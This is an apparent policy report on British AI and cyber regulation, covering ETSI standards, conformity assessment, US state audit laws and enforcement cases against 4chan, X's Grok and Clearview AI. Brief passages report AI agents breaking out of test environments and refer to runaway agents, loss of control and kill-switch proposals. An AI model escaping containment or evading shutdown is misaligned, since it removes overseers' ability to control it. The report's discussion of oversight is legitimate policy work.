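The AI Act standards are also late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026, and in May 2026 ETSI still said they "will underpin" the Act. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. British experts still have some time to influence the texts, but exporters have to prepare without knowing exactly what the standards will require.

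### The precedent of connected devices

Britain had used this method before. In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for connected consumer devices such as baby monitors and smart speakers. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

The standard then helped to shape British law. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers have had to follow three rules based on the original guidelines:

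- no default password shared by every device
- a public contact for people who find security flaws
- a statement of how long the device will receive security updates

The remaining guidelines are still voluntary. The British rules also refer back to the standard, so a manufacturer can comply with them by meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645. For example, the standard requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how soon they will acknowledge a report and give updates, according to HackerOne's *ETSI 303 645*.

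Finland, Singapore and Germany drew on the standard when creating labels that tell shoppers how secure a device is. In 2021 Singapore and Finland agreed to recognise each other's labels, which was easier because both schemes used the same standard. The British code therefore helped the two schemes work together, even though Britain was not part of their agreement.

When the EU introduced security rules for wireless devices, which have applied since August 2025, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a new set of standards, EN 18031, instead of using EN 303 645. A company whose smart doorbell meets EN 303 645 has probably done much of the work needed to comply, but it would need to meet EN 18031 as well to be legally presumed compliant.

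| | Connected devices | AI cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| Technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Effect in UK law | Three rules, from April 2024 | None so far |
| Legal presumption in the EU | No; the Commission requested other standards | No; CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI Act standards |

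The device standard took 20 months from the first code, about twice as long as the AI standard. The British law on devices took almost four more years. If ministers want part of the AI code to bind companies, they will need a law as well as a standard.

### Does it make systems safer?

The history of EN 303 645 is good evidence that a British code can change foreign rules, but weak evidence that such a code reduces attacks. A label or certificate records what a manufacturer did before it sold a device. Old devices stay in people's homes for years, and the number of attacks depends on criminals as well as manufacturers.

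There is even less evidence for the AI standard. ETSI's article of May 2026 doesn't report how many companies follow it or whether those companies suffer fewer successful attacks. National adoption is not evidence of either, because every participating country has to list the standard even if no one there uses it.

A proper test of whether the standard makes chatbots more secure would be fairly cheap. Researchers could attack a sample of chatbots, with their owners' permission, before and after the owners adopted the standard, and compare the results with those for similar chatbots whose owners had not adopted it. Testing only afterwards would be misleading, because companies that volunteer for a security standard are probably more careful to begin with.

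### When the route works and when it fails

This route works best for practices that engineers broadly agree on and an outsider can check. A tester can compare two new baby monitors to see whether they have the same password. Much of the AI standard is similar. An auditor can see whether a company keeps logs, has an inventory or has restricted its chatbot's access to the order database.

Such requirements can reduce duplicated work even without a legal presumption. A-Team Insight's *Navigating Divergent AI Regulation*, a report on a webinar for financial firms, argues that shared standards help companies meet overlapping EU and UK duties, and that British regulators treat recognised standards as evidence of good practice. The argument is sensible, though the article confuses harmonised standards with the "regulatory technical standards" used in EU financial law.

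Other provisions are much harder to check. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires companies to ensure that AI systems can "withstand" adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify how many attacks or how often they may succeed. Suppose that each attempt to trick one chatbot has a 1% chance of success, and each attempt on another has a 0.01% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 tries is:

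first chatbot: 1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

second chatbot: 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Both companies could point to a test in which the model resisted at least 99% of attacks, yet the first chatbot would almost certainly fail against a patient attacker. A foreign regulator who knew only that both complied with the standard could not tell them apart. Standards bodies can't solve this by vote if researchers don't yet know how to measure security. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, warned in an earlier report that some aspects of AI security were still being researched.

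They can still agree on test methods first, as AISI and its foreign partners have begun to do. ETSI has already written separate guidance on assessing systems against EN 304 223. Limiting permissions also helps while measurement is poor, because it reduces the damage when someone tricks the model.

Speed is a more difficult problem. The AI code became a standard quickly because Britain brought a finished text that it had already consulted on. CEN and CENELEC had to write standards for a whole statute and took much longer. Even a standard adopted quickly can soon be out of date. EN 304 223 has no provision specifically on AI agents, which by the summer of 2026 were breaking out of test environments. It requires developers to keep development environments separate, but mainly to protect training data. ETSI could issue a new specification in a few months and follow it with a revised standard,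 if its members agreed on what to require.

Critics also fear that large companies dominate the drafting, since they can afford to send experts to every meeting. This fear has some basis in ETSI's rules, which let groups representing consumers and small firms comment on a draft European standard but not vote on it. National bodies have the final vote, which limits what companies can push through, but by then the committee has settled most of the text.

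The AI code is only partial evidence against the charge. ETSI barely changed its requirements, so companies did not weaken them there, but they may have had little reason to try. The British text already let operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing safeguards, and made independent testing optional. A stricter code would better test how far companies control the process. Ministers could pay for consumer groups and academics to attend, which would cost little compared with a new regulator.

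ETSI would be poorly suited to setting the limit on how much help an AI model can give with a biological weapon, because the tests are secret and the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. A voluntary standard also cannot force a developer to report a runaway agent, but it could specify what such a report should contain. Companies and governments could start using that specification before Parliament made reporting compulsory.

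## Getting a UK approval accepted abroad

Regulators and customers usually want someone outside a company to confirm that it has followed a standard. Companies cannot legally sell some products, including many medical devices, without that confirmation. A British assessor can be competent to give it but have no legal power to do so for sales in the EU.

### How an assessment gains legal force

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its requirements. When an outside assessor carries it out, the result gains legal force in four steps.

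1. **Accreditation.** A national body checks that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain this is UKAS, the national accreditation service.
2. **Designation.** A government authorises the assessor to work under a particular law. The EU calls such an assessor a "notified body", and Great Britain calls it an "approved body".
3. **Certificate.** The assessor examines the product and the company's files, and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements.
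4. **Market access.** The manufacturer puts the CE mark (for the EU) or the UKCA mark (for Great Britain) on the product and may then sell it.

Accreditation is fairly well recognised abroad, because accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to treat each other's work as equivalent. Designation is not. Orgalim (2025), which represents European technology manufacturers, points out that British assessors can no longer certify products for CE marking since Britain left the EU. This change did not reflect any decline in their laboratories or staff.

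British assessors can get round this by opening a company in the EU. BSI, for example, certifies medical devices for the EU through its Dutch subsidiary. The group keeps the business, but the certificates are legally Dutch.

Under the usual kind of mutual recognition agreement, a British body could test products against EU rules and the EU would accept the results, and vice versa. Britain would not need to copy the EU's AI Act, but its assessors would need to know it well.

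### Who may assess a high-risk AI system in the EU

Many companies don't need an outside assessor. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems for recruitment or credit scoring assess their own systems. A British provider can do this in the UK, although it must appoint a representative in the EU and register the system there. A British assurance firm can help prepare the documentation.

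A notified body must assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or an EU substitute for them. For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often requires assessment by a notified body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this reliance on product law leads to a classification that takes too little account of risks specific to AI. If they are right, a country that accepts EU certificates also accepts that weakness.

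Article 39 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 39*, sets two conditions for authorising assessors from outside the EU. The EU must have an agreement with the assessor's country, and the assessor must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Authorisation is still not guaranteed, because the text uses the word "may". Recital 127 in the Act's introduction, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports mutual recognition of results from competent assessors wherever they are based, but a recital creates no right that a British firm could enforce.

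Britain has no such agreement with the EU. It proposed one on conformity assessment in 2025, but the Commission dismissed the idea, according to Encompass' *Alignment on goods*. The *Brexit 10 years report* graded the subject "No Progress" in June 2026. EU governments have authorised talks on an agreement with South Korea, according to UK in Changing Europe's *UK EU Divergence Tracker Q1 2026*, so the EU does not object to such agreements in principle.

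Switzerland's experience suggests that an agreement would not guarantee permanent acceptance of UK approvals. The medical device part of the Swiss agreement with the EU lapsed in May 2021 because the EU would not update it during a wider dispute over their relations. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU, although nobody had found fault with Swiss assessors.

Britain has done better elsewhere. It signed a mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland in 2022, and the UK government's *UK/Switzerland* (2026) records a further exchange of notes about it. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement, which Britain joined in December 2024, requires members to treat each other's assessors no less favourably than their own. A British assessor still needs approval in Japan or Canada, but it can apply on the same terms as a local firm.

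### Britain's one-way recognition of EU marks

Britain accepts many EU approvals without getting anything in return. Since 2024 the law in Great Britain has recognised the CE mark indefinitely for many goods, including toys and machinery. For medical devices, according to MHRA (2026) slides, recognition ends on 30 June 2028 for general devices approved under the EU's old directives, and on 30 June 2030 for those that meet its current regulations.

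In February 2026 the MHRA proposed to make recognition of CE marking under the current regulations indefinite. It had a strong practical reason. About 90% of devices on the British market rely on CE marking, according to Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026), so hospitals could run short of equipment if recognition ended suddenly, even though the equipment would be as safe as before.

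The policy helps patients and manufacturers but takes work from British assessors. Suppose a British certificate costs £40,000 and an EU one £60,000. A company that sells in both places buys only the EU certificate and saves the £40,000 a British assessor would have earned. Under mutual recognition, the British assessor could also compete for the £60,000 job.

One-way recognition also weakens Britain's position in negotiations. EU manufacturers can already sell in Great Britain with a CE mark, so a mutual agreement would give them little extra access. Orgalim still wants one, because more assessors would mean shorter waits and lower fees for EU companies too. Ministers could threaten to stop recognising the mark, but 90% of devices depend on it, so carrying out the threat would hurt British hospitals first.

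Recognition can be partial. Under an MHRA proposal, most CE-marked devices would enter Britain freely, but the few that fall into a higher risk class under British rules than under EU rules would go through a separate reliance route. The regulator would therefore keep an extra check on those devices.

### Imaging software from Leeds

A hypothetical company in Leeds makes software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. It wants to sell it to hospitals in Great Britain, Germany and the United States.

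In Germany, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. No assessor established in Britain qualifies, so the company hires one in the EU. The certificate is valid in every member state, so Germany does not need to approve the software again. On the current timetable, the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products will apply from 2 August 2028. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed applying the Act to medical devices mainly through device law, so the company should check the final rules before it prepares a separate AI file.

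**Great Britain.** The company registers the software with the MHRA and relies on its EU certificate. It does not need a British approved body.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes its own decision and does not accept a British or EU certificate instead. Software like this usually goes through the "510(k)" process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the American market.

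The company therefore needs two approvals for three markets. If it had started with a British approved body, it would have needed three. The British approval is the least valuable of the three for a British exporter because it is useful only in Britain.

| | Great Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and risk files | Reuse of the EU files | Full files for the notified body | Reuse, in the FDA's format |
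| Quality system | Same system | Audit by the notified body | Same system, but the FDA can inspect it |
| Study of accuracy | Reuse | Main study | Reuse if it represents American patients and scanners |
| Outside approval | None beyond the EU certificate, until June 2030 | New certificate | New FDA clearance |
| Local steps | MHRA registration | Representative in the EU | FDA registration and a US agent |

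The quality system is easy to reuse because all three markets use the same international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA incorporated it into its rules with effect from February 2026.

The accuracy study is harder to reuse. In October 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, which the EU did not sign. The principles include keeping test data separate from training data, using data that represents the intended patients, testing how well the doctor and the software perform together, and monitoring the software after release.

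These principles help the Leeds company most if it reads them before starting its study. If it tests the software only on scans from Yorkshire hospitals, the FDA may ask whether the results hold for American patients and machines, and the company may have to run a second study. If it includes an American hospital from the start, one study could satisfy all three authorities, but none has promised to accept it, and the principles contain no pass mark.

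### Relying on American approval instead

The company may soon have another option. On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would let devices authorised in the US, Canada or Australia enter the British market without a UKCA mark (Chen, 2026). The manufacturer would apply for a Certificate of International Reliance. This route does not cover EU approvals, which the MHRA is handling separately, according to Hogan Lovells. The original plan excluded some software, but the government reversed this (Trust, *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach*).

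In March the MHRA expected the regulations to come into force in 2027, subject to Parliament. If they do, the Leeds company could go to the FDA first and use that approval in Great Britain, but it would still need approval from a notified body to sell in Germany. It would again need two approvals for three markets, so the order in which it seeks them should depend on where it expects to earn money soonest.

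This recognition is also one-way, since the FDA has not offered to accept MHRA approvals in return and the joint principles do not commit it to doing so.

### Approving changes in advance

AI software differs from a scanner or a scalpel in that its developer may want to retrain it every few months. If each new version needed full approval, hospitals would often use an outdated one.

In October 2023, the three regulators published a second set of principles, on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results would stop a change from going ahead. The regulators agreed that a plan should be limited in scope, transparent, and based on risk and evidence, and that it should cover the product's whole life.

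The Leeds company might plan to retrain its model once a year on new scans. It would release each new version only if it still found at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans, and did no worse than before for any major patient group. If the FDA authorises this plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A switch from chest scans to brain scans would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

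The MHRA's draft regulations would put such plans into British law. Similarly, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider set out in advance and that the first assessment covered. EU device law may still require the notified body to approve a change that could affect safety or performance.

If the company sells in Great Britain under its EU certificate, it will probably have to wait for the notified body before it updates the software there, even if the MHRA would have accepted the plan. British patients could therefore get updates later than American ones, with hospitals in Leeds using the 2027 version while American hospitals used the 2028 one. The company would also have to monitor both versions for faults. It should therefore agree the same plan with the notified body and the FDA as far as it can, and consider the American route into Great Britain once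 it exists.

### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

Frontier models have no equivalent of the CE mark. No government in the comparison certifies a model as safe, so a British assurer has no certificate for other countries to recognise. It can instead sell tests and audits to developers who need them under foreign law.

The British government wants more firms to offer AI assurance. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and suggests it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed. The roadmap mentions more than 524 companies in the market and an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the industry depends a lot on who counts as an assurer.

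The paper found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Officials considered certifying individual professionals, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms, and chose to start with individuals. Firms offer such varied services that a common test for accreditation would be hard to write, and certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves British firms without the credential that foreign regulators understand best.

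A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, launched in June 2026. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurers need and map the information they need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Certification will come later, probably starting with auditors. Even if the consortium keeps to schedule, it will finish its first-year work only about six months before the first Illinois audits.

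UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. That could help a British certifier win foreign customers, though the certificate would not show that a particular model was safe.

### Could a British firm do the American audits?

Illinois and California have written rules for auditors, and neither state requires auditors to be American. The Illinois rules cover annual audits of large frontier developers (Illinois General Assembly). California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

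| | Illinois, from January 2028 | California, from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of business | No condition | No condition |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring frontier safety experts | A team with the skills for the particular audit |
| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer; no fee that depends on the result | No interest that would impair independence; no audits of the auditor's own work |
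| Method | Generally accepted auditing standards | Widely recognised standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Official permission | None | Registration and an annual fee |

A British firm could therefore qualify in both states. It would not need a British certificate, although one might help it demonstrate competence. California asks auditors to list any certificates they hold. The firm could not honestly advertise its registration in California as an endorsement by the state.

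The independence rules may cause more trouble than the auditor's location. A London consultancy that helped a developer design its safety controls could not audit those controls in California. It also could not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had worked for the developer on the matters under audit. Britain has few frontier AI experts, and many of them have worked at Google DeepMind, so a firm that wants to audit Google should plan its hiring early.

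California treats accountants licensed there as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own professional standards. A British accountant without permission to practise in California would have to meet each rule separately.

There may be room for new auditors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack safety expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience. According to The X Radio, the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech was more optimistic, pointing to small specialist firms and large international accounting firms. A partnership between a British safety laboratory and an accounting firm would have both safety expertise and audit experience.

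California's registry covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but SB 53 does not require an audit, which limits the registry's relevance to frontier models. An audit done only for Illinois probably falls outside it. But the two states ask for nearly the same safety framework, so a developer may want one auditor to check compliance with both states' laws, and that auditor would have to register. AISI would probably not need to register, because it tests for dangerous capabilities rather than legal compliance.

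A second Californian law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to use them, but an audit that meets the state's standards can count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Officials must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. They must also allow, as far as practicable, the reuse of audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

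The reuse clause offers British work the best opportunity in any of these laws because it does not exclude foreign audits. The British consortium could send its draft skills framework to California while officials there are still writing the criteria. The software industry group BSA objected that a scheme specific to one state was premature. If each state wrote its own scheme, a British firm would need repeated approvals in America, as the Leeds company does across three markets.

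The US government could still limit a British auditor's work by issuing another order like the one that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such an order might not stop the auditor from reading policies and records, which makes up most of an Illinois audit, but it could stop the auditor from checking any claim that required using the model. A British firm could reduce the risk by including American staff in its team.

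### The danger of weak assessors

Recognising other countries' approvals is only as safe as the worst assessor covered. The best-known failure in Europe involved breast implants made by the French company PIP, which secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system. About 47,000 British women had the implants by the time France withdrew them in 2010. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, but a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

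Manufacturers can make the problem worse by choosing their assessor. Suppose nine assessors each miss 10% of dangerous products and a tenth misses 50%. If the manufacturers of dangerous products spread themselves evenly across the ten, the system misses 14% of those products. If half of them go to the lax assessor, the system misses 30% (half of 50% plus half of 10%), even though no assessor has become worse.

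The PIP case is a good argument against accepting every foreign certificate automatically, but not against recognition itself. PIP's assessor was in the EU's own system, and a purely British one could have been just as careless. The governments involved need to be able to find a weak assessor and stop relying on it.

A regulator can check assessors by retesting a random sample of the products they pass. Suppose a good assessor wrongly passes 2% of products and a poor one 20%. If the regulator retested 20 products from each and investigated any assessor with two or more failures, it would catch the poor assessor about 93% of the time and wrongly suspect the good one about 6% of the time. Britain could do this for imaging software without repeating every approval.

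Regulators can also inspect assessors together, as those in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US do with firms that audit medical device manufacturers. Each regulator can then use the firms' audit reports. EU device law makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, because a manufacturer must tell a notified body (an approved assessor) if another has refused its application.

Sampling would not work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. If a British auditor checks two companies a year, a regulator cannot learn much from its failure rate. The regulator would need to read the audits and the evidence behind them. Illinois makes that difficult, since even its own officials normally receive a redacted report. California requires registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, protects auditors' employees who report misconduct to the state,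 and can remove an auditor from the registry.

Britain could reasonably ask for these powers before it relied on a foreign auditor, and offer the same to any government that relied on a British one. An agreement should name the assessors it covers, limit each to the work it has shown it can do, and let either side suspend an assessor immediately without ending the agreement. It should also give both regulators access to the full audit file, because a British regulator would otherwise have to take a foreign auditor's conclusion on trust.

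## Applying UK rules to AI companies abroad

Agreements between regulators work for companies that cooperate. A company with no office, staff or bank account in Britain can ignore a British regulator, and its own government may take its side. The Online Safety Act and data protection law still apply to such companies, and the Cyber Bill would too. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach, the application of a country's law to conduct or companies outside its borders.

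### From a link with Britain to a blocked service

Enforcement across a border usually goes through five steps.

1. **A link with the UK.** The regulator shows that the law covers the company, for example because it has many British users.
2. **A demand for information.** The regulator asks for documents such as a risk assessment. Ignoring the request is itself a breach, so a company can owe a fine before anyone has judged whether its service is safe.
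3. **A penalty.** The regulator sets a fine and may add a daily charge until the company complies.
4. **Collection.** British courts can enforce an unpaid fine against money or property in Britain. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so an American company with nothing in Britain can simply decline to pay.
5. **Restriction.** The regulator turns to businesses within its reach. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a company, or internet providers and app stores to block it.

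| | Online Safety Act | UK data protection law | Cyber Bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with the UK | Many UK users, a UK target market, or a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK | Offering goods or services to people in the UK, or monitoring their behaviour there | Providing a covered service in the UK, or designation as a critical supplier |
| Highest ordinary fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
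| If the company refuses | Court orders against payment firms, advertisers, app stores and internet providers | Orders to stop using data, but no power to block a service | Ministers can direct regulated bodies in Britain on national security grounds |

Companies rarely dispute that Parliament can write laws like these. The difficulties usually start at collection.

### 4chan refuses to pay

4chan, an anonymous American message board, isn't an AI company, but its case tests what Ofcom can do to a business with no assets in Britain. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, and received neither. That October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000.

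In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to stop children seeing pornography. It had not yet collected any of the first fine, and 4chan's lawyer made clear that the company would not pay the new fines either.

4chan and another message board, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025, arguing that the British demands violated their right to free speech under the US constitution. Ofcom claimed immunity as a foreign public body, which would protect it from the lawsuit but wouldn't help it collect the money.

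Other companies have reacted to the Act by leaving the UK. Civitai, an American site where people share AI image models, blocked British visitors in July 2025, saying it could not bear the cost and legal risk of complying. Ofcom had not fined it. The site stayed open to visitors from other countries, and people in Britain could still reach it by disguising their location with a virtual private network (VPN).

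### X changes Grok before any fine

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were producing sexualised images of real women and children with its chatbot, Grok, made by X's owner, xAI. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. Two days later, peers pressed the Home Office minister Lord Hanson on what Ofcom was doing (Parallel Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

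X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, X said it had stopped the platform's Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. At that point Ofcom had made no finding and set no fine. It welcomed the change but kept the investigation open. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still sometimes get sexualised images of people who had not consented.

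It is hard to say how much of the change Ofcom caused. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the weekend before, and authorities in California and the EU were also asking questions. X also has more to lose in Britain than 4chan, because it sells advertising there. If X had worldwide revenue of $3 billion, its maximum fine would be $300 million.

The case also exposed a gap in the Act. The Act covers X because it is a social network, but a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, without searching the web or letting people share content, can fall outside it. Ofcom said in February that this gap prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

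### Clearview AI and the limits of jurisdiction

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and built a face-recognition database that police can search. In May 2022 the ICO fined it £7.55 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in Britain. Clearview appealed. It had no office in Britain and said its only customers were law enforcement and national security bodies outside Britain and their contractors.

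The First-tier Tribunal accepted in October 2023 that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain. It cancelled the fine anyway, because it thought data protection law did not cover services for foreign governments carrying out state functions.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects foreign states themselves but not a private company that sells to them. It also interpreted monitoring broadly to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for possible later use. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. The ICO cannot collect a fine until all appeals have ended, so it had received nothing three years and five months after issuing this one.

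The ruling still helps the ICO with other AI companies. A foreign company that builds profiles of British people from scraped photographs can now expect the law to cover it, even if it has no British customers. It is less clear whether the law covers a developer that trains a general language model on scraped text, because training a model doesn't obviously count as monitoring anyone. If the developer offers the model to people in Britain, the ICO can rely on that instead.

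Other European regulators have struggled too. France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and another €5.2 million the next year for not showing it had complied. A lawsuit in Clearview's own country achieved more. In May 2022, the same month as the British fine, Clearview settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the US.

British officials could use the same approach with frontier developers. If AISI found that a developer had broken its published safety framework, Britain could send the evidence to California's attorney general, who can sue under SB 53 without these problems of jurisdiction or collection.

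### The power to extend the Online Safety Act

Ministers can now close the gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots without a new Act, because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them amend it by regulations. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that Lord Hanson promised peers the government would consult first and that both Houses would have to approve the regulations. Hanson said the power had to be broad because no stable technical line separates one kind of chatbot from another.

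The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron objected that the power gave one minister too much freedom and the public "no promise of protection". Peers approved the power by 83 votes to 64. They also passed her amendment, by 203 to 148, to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for the risk. She cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings.

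A Lords vote does not become law unless the Commons agrees. Lord Hanson also objected that the new crimes would apply only to companies based in the UK. Ministers can avoid that problem by amending the Online Safety Act, because its test of a UK link already covers foreign services. But Kidron's point about timing was fair, because nine months after the Grok scandal ministers had still not used this power, so it had not yet changed what any chatbot company must do.

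### The AI clause in the Cyber Bill

For most of 2026 ministers resisted putting AI in the Cyber Bill. In February a minister asked an MP to withdraw amendments on AI incidents because the bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). In July parliamentarians complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). By 12 October the government was considering how the bill could cover loss of control over AI, according to a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled its AI clause a week later.

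Accounts of the clause differ widely. Smith writes that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and sanction them if they refused. Miller describes a power to gather information after an incident involving an AI agent. Telecompaper reports that the aim is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and that secondary legislation will follow consultation with industry.

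These accounts are compatible if the clause mostly lets ministers create powers later. Smith would then be describing the most that future regulations could contain, and Miller would be describing the purpose ministers have stated so far. On that reading, no developer has to accept an inspection or run a test until ministers make regulations. Companies should check the wording of the final Act before relying on either account.

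### Which developers could be suppliers

The bill applies to organisations that provide the services it covers in the UK, wherever they are established, as Travers Smith explains. A minister told the Lords, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that those covered include data centres above a certain size, medium and large IT service providers, and companies that manage large electricity flows to smart appliances. AI developers are not listed as a separate category. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to Clause 7 to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included AI models and agents.

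An AI company abroad could also come under the bill by being designated a critical supplier. As introduced, the bill allows this only if the supplier deals directly with an essential service, relies on computer systems to do so, and could cause serious disruption if those systems failed. Whether an AI company meets these conditions depends on how the essential service, such as an electricity company, gets its model.

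| How the model reaches the electricity company | Could the developer be a critical supplier? |
|---|---|
| The company buys access from the developer | Yes, if an incident could seriously disrupt the power supply |
| It buys access through a cloud company | Probably not; the cloud company is the direct supplier |
| It downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers | Probably not; it no longer relies on the developer's systems |
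| An attacker uses the model to break in | No; the developer supplies the company with nothing |

Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model could be covered too, but that is hard to reconcile with these conditions. An amendment to Clause 12 from Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones would have covered suppliers that work through intermediaries, including a developer that supplies its model through a cloud company. It might also have helped cover open-weight models. Without such a change, the supplier route leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry MPs most.

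For a frontier developer with $30 billion in turnover, the ordinary maximum fine of 4% would be $1.2 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London, so Britain could collect from their assets there. A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco with no British business could refuse to pay, as 4chan did.

The bill is close to the end of its passage. MPs debated it again in late November, after the Lords had added the AI provisions, and it was due back in the Lords in December. Even after it becomes law, the regulations could take much longer.

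### Scrutiny, access and retaliation

Smith first objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving a single Monday as probably the only real chance to examine it. MPs did get a later debate, but they learned little from it because the minister could not give an example of what the clause would cover.

The AI clause was also part of a much larger rewrite. Mondaq counted 64 government amendments, and Lord Holmes tabled another 48. A later amendment by Lord Clement-Jones records that the Lords committee that checks ministers' powers had objected even to a minor power to change by regulation what official reports on cyber security law must cover. A power to inspect foreign companies deserves at least as much attention.

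Ministers reply that they will consult before making regulations, and Narayan promised to work with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. That is a fair answer on detail, but MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. Ministers could answer much of the criticism by publishing draft regulations before the final votes.

The second objection is that developers will keep their models out of Britain. Smith cites GovAI's count of delayed releases, but the researchers mostly blamed data protection law for those delays. Her better argument is that a country without tools like OpenAI's would be slower to find software flaws, which would weaken its cyber defence. In October someone used those tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use.

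Narayan reported that officials in two pilot schemes used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of government code. That work would suffer without access to the best models. Ministers have mainly relied on diplomacy to keep that access, including a meeting with leading developers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

That does not show what would happen after a British fine or inspection order. A developer is unlikely to give up British customers to avoid filing a short incident report, but it might do so to avoid handing over its model weights. Regulators could start with questions a developer can answer from documents it already has and save intrusive demands for serious incidents.

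Critics also fear retaliation from the US government, which has already used tariffs and trade talks to press Britain on digital rules. Ministers have said less about this risk. Their safest course is to apply the clause equally to British, Chinese and American companies, because the clause would then be harder to present as an attack on American business.

### The rejected emergency shutdown powers

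Some MPs and peers wanted ministers to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, backed the plan and reproduces its text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Eleven MPs also backed the plan.

The proposal would have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Ministers would have given data centres as much notice as possible so that they could challenge an order in the High Court. Valerie Vaz MP lists the three amendments that MPs voted on in June, and the proposal was not among them. One of the three, which called for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77.

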